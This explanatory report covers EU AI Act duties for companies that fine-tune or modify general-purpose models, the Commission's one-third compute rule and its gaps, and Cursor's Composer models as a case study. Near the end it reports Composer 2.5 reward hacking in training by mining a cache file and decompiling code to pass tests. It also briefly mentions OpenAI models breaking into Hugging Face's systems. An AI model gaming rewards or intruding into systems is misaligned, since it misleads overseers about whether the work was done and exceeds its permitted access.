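# Obligations on those who fine-tune or modify general-purpose AI models

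## Background: modified models and the two tiers of duties in the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The usual examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Few companies train such a model from scratch, but many more take another developer's model, train it further on their own data, and sell or publish the result. The European Union (EU) AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. A company that modifies another developer's model therefore needs to know whether the law will regard it as the provider of the modified version.

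The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call such a company a "downstream modifier". The term covers anyone who changes a general-purpose model, except the original provider and those acting on its behalf. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

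### How developers train and modify a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. It computes each prediction using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the developer starts with random parameters and runs batches of text through the network, often trillions of tokens in total. After each batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities and has traditionally taken most of the computing.

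The original developer usually keeps modifying the model before release, and an outsider with a copy of the weights can use the same methods. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the data and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Continued pre-training repeats the original procedure on more text, such as legal documents or a language that the original data barely covered. Fine-tuning in the narrow sense uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers, and mostly changes how the model responds. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, the developer of a coding assistant might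 have the model write many thousands of software patches and reward the ones that pass a project's tests.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It can pass on abilities for a fraction of the cost of training the teacher. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models of the same architecture, for example by averaging them, and needs almost no training. A company that only writes instructions for a model or connects it to a database does not change the model's parameters. In the Act's terms, it has built an AI system around the model.

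### Training compute

Regulators wanted one number that would cover models of very different sizes, and they settled on training compute. This is the total of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions, that a developer spends on training or modifying a model. For many language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

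One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens would take about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP by the formula, or about 1/33,000 of the compute used to train the original. This is also the ratio of the token counts, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations.

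The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, whose parameters sit partly in separate blocks. Each token passes through only a few of these blocks, so P should be the number of parameters active for each token. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for any one token, needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using all 100 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure ten times too high. The formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because it leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts.

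Providers may instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

To decide whether a model belongs in the Act's upper tier, the Commission counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it merges existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too. But if it distills a model, the compute used to train the teacher does not count. A student model can therefore gain many of the capabilities of a teacher trained with a lot of compute and still have a low total.

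### Providers and placing on the market

A provider is the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that commissions a model from a contractor and releases it is the provider, as is a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository. Firms outside the EU fall under the same rules once their models reach the EU market.

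Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission reads this broadly to include offering the model for download or through a programming interface (API), a website chatbot or a mobile app. Even internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. How far this covers models used only inside AI laboratories is a current question. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reported that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model for internal use only. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from this incident and warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act.

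A firm that builds a product on another company's unchanged model is normally the provider of only an AI system, and the upstream developer remains the provider of the model. But if the upstream developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, the firm that brings the model into the EU inside its own product becomes the model's provider.

The Commission treats changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. It regards everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue through each round of fine-tuning. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training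 compute. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who the modifier is, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

### Documentation for every provider, safety work for a few

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. The Commission's indicative criterion is that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the example above falls just below the threshold. However, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be.

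*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office (the European Commission department in charge) or national authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems a second set of documents explaining what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 adds that a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of these duties.

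These are duties to keep records, disclose information and respect copyright. Article 53 does not require a provider to look for dangerous capabilities or to act on any danger that its own tests reveal. The technical file must include evaluation results, however, and a provider that has to record its tests may well test more carefully.

That obligation appears only in the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. The Act uses the term for risks specific to the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or foreseeable, to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to do four further things, which the European Commission explains in its published answers on the guidelines:

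- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and other cyberattacks.

A model enters this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model lags behind the most advanced models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as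 a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so even a large model can fall between them. A dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, for example, takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Unless the Commission designates it or its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, its provider must prepare only documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. The Act's safety duties for models apply only in the upper tier, though it sets separate requirements for AI systems based on their use, such as in recruitment or critical infrastructure, when that use is high-risk.

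Laws other than the AI Act govern liability for harm, which concerns who pays after something has gone wrong. The Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a modifier that is not a "provider" under them may still be liable to an injured person under other laws.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and phrases such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leave open what providers must do in practice. The 2025 Code of Practice provides more detail. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission and the member states accepted it as an adequate way for providers to show that they meet their duties. Its structure follows the two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to all providers, and the chapter on safety and security only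 to providers of models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter requires much more than paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, Commitment 8 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is ordinary corporate governance for a laboratory with thousands of employees, but a start-up of fifteen people would have trouble filling the posts.

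Signing is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not give legal certainty either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Providers below the upper tier may sign up to the safety commitments but do not have to.

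### Where safety duties should begin

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2026. The 10^25 threshold was in dispute before enforcement began. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms. By April 2026, tens of models looked set to pass the existing threshold within months, and Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would spare some firms a real expense, but it would also move their models, regardless of their capabilities, into the tier where the only presumed duties are documentation and copyright.

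The same difficulty arises for every follower, meaning any developer outside the leading laboratories, including one that builds on someone else's model. If the law gives followers the full set of safety duties, a small firm may have to evaluate and secure a model whose pre-training it neither ran nor saw, and some firms will decide not to build. If the law excuses them, a highly capable model can reach the public after changes that its original developer never tested, and nobody may have a duty to assess the changed version. A safety floor would require every developer in a class to do a minimum of risk assessment and risk reduction, which documentation alone would not satisfy. The question is whether the present rules hold followers to such a floor.

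## The European Commission's one-third rule

No article of the AI Act specifies when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The legislators touched on the question only in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. Recital 97 notes that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, a modifier's duties should cover only the modification. For example, the modifier could add a description of its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. The two recitals imply that some modifiers become providers, but they contain no test for which ones.

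The Act is more precise about AI systems than about general-purpose models. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes over the provider's role. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider's conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), five compliance professionals, note in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not explicitly use this concept for general-purpose models.

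The European Commission therefore borrowed a principle from the law on ordinary goods. Under its Blue Guide, a manual on EU product rules, a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Someone who rebuilds a machine for a different job might therefore become its manufacturer, while someone who only repaints it does not. The Commission concluded that only some modifications of a model should make the modifier a provider, and it then had to decide how large those modifications must be.

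### From a fixed threshold to a relative one

The first numbers were two fixed thresholds that the AI Office proposed in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document open for comment for a month. The AI Office planned at the time to treat a model as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP of training compute. A modifier would have become a provider after using more than a third of that, roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, however large the original model was. The law firm Pinsent Masons read this threshold the same way. The safety duties had a separate threshold of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

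The final guidelines of 18 July 2025 kept the one-third fraction but applied it to a different quantity, the compute used to train the particular model that the company modifies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, lists the threshold as the same in both, but the two texts set different thresholds.

In the earlier example of a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP), a modifier would have become the provider under the draft after about 8 billion tokens of further training. The final rule raises this threshold to 5 trillion tokens, about 630 times as many.

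The draft also set separate thresholds for the two groups of duties. A company that used 10^23 FLOP to modify one of the most advanced models would have had to document its changes but not assess their risks. The final version has one threshold for both, so the same company now has no duties as a model provider unless the Commission finds the modification significant on other grounds.

The final rules on modifiers also omit a proposal from the AI Office's draft. Under that proposal, a modifier would have taken on the safety duties if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP but the compute for the original model and the modification together exceeded that threshold, provided that the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, because its provider had no duty to do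 so.

Dropping this condition opened a gap. If a modifier uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modification is 22% of the original compute, so the modifier is not a provider by the one-third test, and the original provider's model stays in the lower tier. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives 10^25.

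The AI Office had wanted to apply its fixed thresholds to the original developer's own later work too, which would have made a heavily retrained version a distinct model with its own documentation and risk assessment. The final guidelines treat all such versions as one model. The European Commission explains on its AI Act Service Desk, a help service for companies, that developers constantly make small changes and that it is hard at present to define which of them matter. The Commission needed a threshold for outsiders, who have no duties under these articles unless they count as providers, but not for original providers, whose duties continue in any case.

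### Significant change and its indicator

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it changes the model significantly. Using more than a third of the original compute is an "indicative criterion" for such a change. The draft guidelines had presumed that a modifier above this threshold was a provider.

In principle, then, a company that used 1% of the original compute could become a provider if its modification had a large enough effect. Endal and colleagues read the guidelines this way, and so does Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). However, the European Commission states in its published answers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, and it has named no other indicator. The Commission described exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 FLOP criterion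 and gave a page of examples, but it gave no exceptions or examples for modifications. A company below a third can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, but it cannot be certain.

Orrick sees another way a company below the one-third threshold might become a provider. It reads the Blue Guide as suggesting that a licensee who places the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark is responsible for it, whatever the size of the change. This would cover many fine-tuned models. Orrick's reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes the provider "only if" there is a significant change, and the Commission's reading seems the safer guide to what it will enforce.

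The guidelines do not bind courts or, formally, providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice could hold that a small modification with large effects makes the modifier a provider, or that compute is the wrong measure. Because only the Commission enforces the duties on model providers, these questions would most likely reach the Court when a company challenges a Commission decision against that company.

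The European Commission offers a reason for each group of duties that a modifier takes on above the threshold:

- A model that has changed this much will have properties that authorities and companies building on it may need to know about, which justifies the technical documentation.
- A modification of this size has probably used a lot of data, which justifies the copyright policy and the training summary.
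- If the original model has systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change that risk, which justifies the safety duties of Article 55.

These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they give much weaker support for setting it at a third of the original compute. In April 2025, the AI Office gave nearly the same reasons for thresholds that, for the 70-billion-parameter model, began at a 630th of the present level. Neither version includes measurements of how much models change with different amounts of additional training. The reason for the safety duties also implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful in cases where fine-tuning with little compute removes a model's safeguards.

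### Why the threshold is relative

The Commission's argument for a relative threshold is about fairness between large and small models. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, in proportion to the number of parameters. A fixed threshold therefore catches companies that modify large models after much less data. With the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the ratio works out as follows:

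modification compute / original compute ≈ (6 × P × D_mod) / (6 × P × D_orig) = D_mod / D_orig

D_mod is the number of tokens used in the modification, and D_orig is the number used in the original training. The number of parameters, P, cancels, so a modifier of a dense model in effect becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The rule treats models equally regardless of their size, as the Commission intended, but it allows more modification of models that were trained for longer. The annex to the guidelines lists one model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens and another with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. A modifier of the smaller model reaches the one-third threshold after 12 trillion tokens, and a modifier of the larger one after 4 trillion. Developers often train small models on very large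 amounts of text to make them cheap to run, so companies that modify those models can do the most further training before they reach the threshold.

A relative threshold also has no upper limit, because it rises with the compute used to train the original model. If that model took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk. A company could then use more than 10^25 FLOP on the modification alone and still not be a provider by this test. If it used the same amount of compute to train a model from scratch, it would have to notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties. The Commission could still find that such a modification is a significant change, and probably should.

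The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more companies to meet it as they use more compute for modifications. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has since built its Composer 2 model by modifying an existing model with more compute than its original training used. The answers on the AI Act Service Desk still give the 2025 version of the rule.

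### What counts as compute

Both parts of the ratio depend on which compute a company has to count, and the European Commission uses two definitions. For a lower-tier model, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has reached that tier, it is the broader cumulative compute.

The choice of definition can change the result considerably. Suppose a company has a model write 100 sample texts of equal length, keeps the best ten and trains a model of the same size on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. For each token of sample length, generating all 100 texts therefore takes about 200 operations per parameter, and training on the ten takes about 60. In the lower tier, only the training operations count. In the cumulative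 count, the company must include all 260, more than four times as much, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible.

This matters for reinforcement learning, which the annex does not mention by name. On a plain reading, the compute used to generate attempts counts toward the cumulative total but not the lower-tier one. A company could therefore use most of its compute to generate attempts for a lower-tier model and remain well below the one-third threshold. It is also unclear which definition applies when a modification moves a model from the lower tier to the upper one.

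The compute that produced merged or inherited weights can be added when deciding whether the finished model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The same method cannot measure the size of a modification, because any fine-tuned model inherits all of the original's weights, and every modifier would immediately be above 100% of the original's training compute. The original compute must therefore be excluded from the modifier's total. But if a company merges the original with a second model, the Commission does not explain whether the second model's training compute counts as part of the modification. If it does, merging two models trained with similar amounts of compute makes the company a provider. Otherwise, the modification consists only of averaging weights, which takes almost no compute.

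Besides the training of the teacher model in distillation, the Commission leaves several items out of the cumulative count:

- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and adversarial testing;
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and exploratory research that only taught its staff something;
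- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory.

Leaving out evaluations is sensible, since testing a model should not bring a company closer to a threshold. The exclusion for distillation has larger effects. A company can train the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens generated by a much stronger one. This training uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.007% of the original compute, but the resulting model may have gained abilities that took the stronger model's developer far more compute to produce. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

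The AI Office had proposed to accept approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines allow estimates a 30% margin of error and expect providers to document their assumptions and method. The wider margin is realistic, but the ratio depends on two estimates. If the estimates of the modification compute and the original compute are each off by up to 30% in opposite directions, a true ratio of a third could be calculated as anything from about 18% to 62%. The errors will often be smaller, and some will cancel if the company uses the same method for both figures. Even so, a company that calculates 30% cannot be sure it is below the threshold.

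### Two examples and the fallback values

Most companies that fine-tune don't need this precision, because their modifications use far less than a third of the original compute. Suppose a company fine-tunes the earlier 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, a substantial set of examples for a specialised assistant. The modification uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.0007% of the original 6.3 × 10^24. The company would have to train on 50,000 times as much data to reach a third. Even continued pre-training on 500 billion tokens, enough to teach the model a new language or profession thoroughly, would use only 3.3% of the original compute.

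This calculation requires the amount of compute used to train the original model, which the modifier may not know. Providers must record that figure in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the European Commission's published answers do not list it among the information given to companies that build on the model. The modifier cannot calculate it from the weights alone, because they show the number of parameters but not the number of tokens used in training.

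If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the one-third threshold with a fixed number of FLOP. That number is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The second example is a model with systemic risk that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10^25, five times the fallback threshold. A company that modifies this model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP has used a tenth of the original compute. If it knows the original figure, it is far below the one-third threshold and has no safety duties under the test. If it does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the same modification exceeds the fallback threshold and makes it a provider with the full set of safety duties.

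The table compares the thresholds, in FLOP, for three original models. The smallest is one of the reference models in the Commission's annex.

| Original model | April 2025 draft | A third of the original | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk, 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^21 for documentation, 3.3 × 10^24 for safety | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

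In the lower tier, the fallback can be even stricter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 63 times lower than the true third, and a modifier would reach it after about 79 billion tokens. The Commission justified the relative threshold as a way to treat large and small models alike. The fallback does not do this, and modifiers face the stricter threshold when the original developer does not share its figures. Most modifiers will probably find some basis for an estimate, given the 30% margin, and they have a strong incentive to look for one.

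### Documentation in the lower tier, full safety duties in the upper

The consequences of crossing the threshold depend on the original model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission follows recital 109 and limits the duties to the modification. The technical documentation covers only the changes, and the copyright policy and training summary cover only the data the modifier used. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

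Endal and colleagues consider these duties manageable, since a company that retrains a model on this scale will usually already have most of the information. But they note that providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which makes it unclear how someone who modifies such a model in the meantime should meet their own duties. The modifier may have to describe their changes in a new chapter of documentation that does not exist yet.

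None of these duties requires the modifier to test the model for dangers or reduce them. A company can replace a third, half or more of an ordinary model's training and still have only paperwork to complete, as long as the modified model stays in the lower tier.

If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is classified the same way. The Commission presumes that the modified model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating its compute to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. It must also meet the same Article 55 duties as the developer of a new model with systemic risk.

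In the draft guidelines, the AI Office wrote that the safety duties were not limited to the modification, and that the modifier should assess the whole modified model anew, using whatever information about the original was available. The final guidelines do not repeat this, but they do not limit the safety duties either, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess the risks of a modification apart from the model that contains it. In its shorter published answers, the European Commission describes a modifier's duties as documenting the modification. That is accurate only for the lower tier, so a company modifying one of the most advanced models should not rely on it.

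Like any other provider in this tier, the modifier may contest the classification, but the duties apply while the Commission considers its argument. A company that has drastically narrowed a model might also claim that the result is no longer a general-purpose model. The AI Office's draft mentioned a model trained only on code as a possible example. The Commission removed that example from the final text and added a footnote stating that text includes code, so makers of coding models now have a weaker case.

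### The consultation and the view from practice

The AI Office sought comments from model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, academics and public authorities. The consultation closed on 22 May 2025, and the member states received a revised version on 30 June. The Commission also took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre. The Commission did not attribute the changes in the final guidelines to particular respondents, but in a footnote it explained why it had raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Several of the reference models below the new figure were research projects by non-commercial groups, such as universities, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover.

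This and the switch to a relative test removed most conceivable modifications from the scope of the rules. Both changes benefited companies that fine-tune models and anyone who publishes adapted versions of open-weight models. They were a setback for anyone who wanted modifiers to assess risk, mainly because they removed the condition for models that exceed 10^25 FLOP only after modification.

According to Endal and colleagues, the consultation revealed two limitations of a compute threshold, which the AI Office acknowledged. A modification may need little compute and still substantially affect a model's risks, and modifiers may be unable to estimate the compute reliably without information from the original provider. The higher thresholds of July 2025 did not address the first problem, since they exempted more modifications. The fallback values address the second, though to the modifier's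 disadvantage. The Commission describes training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and has promised to look for other criteria that smaller companies could apply easily.

Academic lawyers have proposed alternatives to the compute test. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg (2025), as summarised by Endal and colleagues, sort modifications by what the modifier does and how it affects the model. On their view, fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the architecture and the removal of safeguards by manipulating parameters can all be substantial, because they can change the model's behaviour or risk profile. Adjusting a setting such as the randomness of the output, or connecting the model to a database, usually is not substantial. This classification is closer to the Commission's principle of significant change than the compute test is. Its weakness is that a company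 can only apply it by testing the modified model, which the lower tier does not require.

Most of the businesses that Endal and colleagues describe are far from the threshold. One enterprise IT firm sold a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which it had adapted with instructions and access to its customers' documents. The firm was unsure whether selling these chatbots under its own brand made it a model provider. It concluded that it did not, but decided to keep technical documentation of its system anyway. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, obtained a legal opinion and also concluded that it was not a model provider, since it does not alter the underlying model.

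Endal and colleagues see two ways companies can deal with the remaining uncertainty. A cautious company treats every adaptation as a possible trigger for duties and documents it. A more pragmatic one assumes that it has duties only if it passes the compute threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risks, and accepts that it may have to defend that assumption later. They recommend a risk assessment in either case, though this is only advice for a modifier below the one-third threshold.

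### Successive modifiers

A model on a public repository is often modified by several companies in turn. One continues the pre-training, another fine-tunes the result, and another merges that with a different model. If each company stays below the one-third threshold, none of them counts as a provider under the rule, even though the final model may have little in common with the original.

How much training the companies can add in total depends on which model counts as the "original model" for the second company and those after it. The guidelines do not discuss a chain of this kind. If the original is always the first model, three companies can each train the 70-billion-parameter model on just under 5 trillion further tokens. Together they add nearly the 15 trillion that the original developer used. If the original is instead the model that each company received, including all the earlier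 compute, the allowance grows by a third at every step. The three companies can then add just under 5, 6.7 and 8.9 trillion tokens, a total of more than 20 trillion.

Modifications by two companies are enough to take the model over the systemic-risk threshold. If each company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of the original 6.3 × 10^24, the total comes to 1.03 × 10^25. The original provider did not have to assess systemic risk because its model was below the threshold, and under the one-third test neither modifier has to either.

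The objection matters little for ordinary fine-tuning. It would take 50,000 successive rounds of 100 million tokens to add up to a third of that model's training, and no chain of hobbyists or small firms will come near that. Few companies could pay for the trillions of tokens needed to exploit the gap. A single company also could not easily evade the rule by hiring several contractors to modify the model in turn, because the Commission treats a company that has a model developed on its behalf as the provider and would probably add the contractors' work together.

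Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add up the compute when one company modifies a model repeatedly. It advises companies to keep a running total, because the Commission emphasises responsibility over a model's whole life cycle and counts compute cumulatively elsewhere. Adding it up is surely the better reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by splitting one large training run into four smaller ones.

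When independent companies modify a model in turn, the Commission could use the principle of significant change to decide that the last company made a significant change, even with a modest amount of compute. But if it compares the final model only with the version that company received, each step may look insignificant. The condition that the AI Office dropped after the consultation would have dealt with the clearest cases by giving the safety duties to whichever company took the total compute above 10^25 FLOP, as long as that company could reasonably be expected to know the earlier figures. The Commission's annex still adds inherited compute to a model's total, but the guidelines no longer give the safety duties to the company that takes the total over the threshold.

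## Cursor's Composer models: a modification larger than the original training

When the European Commission introduced the one-third rule in July 2025, it expected few companies to reach the threshold. Cursor passed it eight months later, according to the company's own figures. Cursor makes a coding tool in which programmers hand tasks to an AI agent, and in March 2026 it released Composer 2, its own model for that agent. The launch announcement did not mention another developer's model. Users soon found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

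Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, but said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base and the rest was its own training. In a statement of 20 March 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access to the model, through the hosting firm Fireworks AI, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". The public argument was mostly about credit and Kimi's licence, but Cursor's remark about compute matters more for the AI Act because it implies that Cursor is the provider of Composer 2.

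### How Cursor trained the models

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Training started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. Cursor chose it for its speed and its results on internal tests, including one of how well it predicted the text of Cursor's codebase.

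The first phase was continued pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. Cursor spent most of this phase's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then extended the length to 256,000 tokens so the model could work with large codebases, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether this phase would improve the later reinforcement learning, Cursor tried the same recipe on a much smaller model from the Qwen family. It produced three versions using different amounts of compute, then gave each an identical round of reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

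The second phase was reinforcement learning on a large set of programming problems. For each problem, the model made several attempts inside a working copy of a codebase, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor rewarded correct and concise code, gave smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalized habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. It then updated all of the model's parameters. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, and a single cluster managed hundreds of thousands of these machines.

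The training improved the model's coding ability considerably, though the size of the gain depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran the test, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the same model, which would make the gain only 0.7 points. The larger gain on CursorBench is unsurprising, since Cursor trained the model in an imitation of its own product.

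Composer 2.5 followed later in 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a codebase, and the model in training must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Cursor also added a more precise form of feedback. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, for example, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's predictions change. It then trains the model to make the improved predictions without the reminder.

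The larger set of tasks led Composer 2.5 to sometimes earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor detected these cases with monitoring agents and said that training at this scale requires increasing care.

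### The modifier's share of the compute

The commonly repeated figure for Composer 2.5 is that 85% of the compute went into additional training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* attributes this figure to Cursor, and it appears on the company's product page, *Composer*. The chart beside it has separate segments for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training, so the remaining 15% appears to cover both of Moonshot's models. The estimate for Composer 2 also comes from Cursor. Both are rounded figures that Cursor published to show how much of the work was its own.

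If a quarter of the total compute came from the base, the modification used three times the original compute (75/25). For Composer 2.5, it used about 5.7 times the original compute (85/15). The threshold under the one-third rule is a third of the original compute, so the two models exceed it by factors of 9 and 17.

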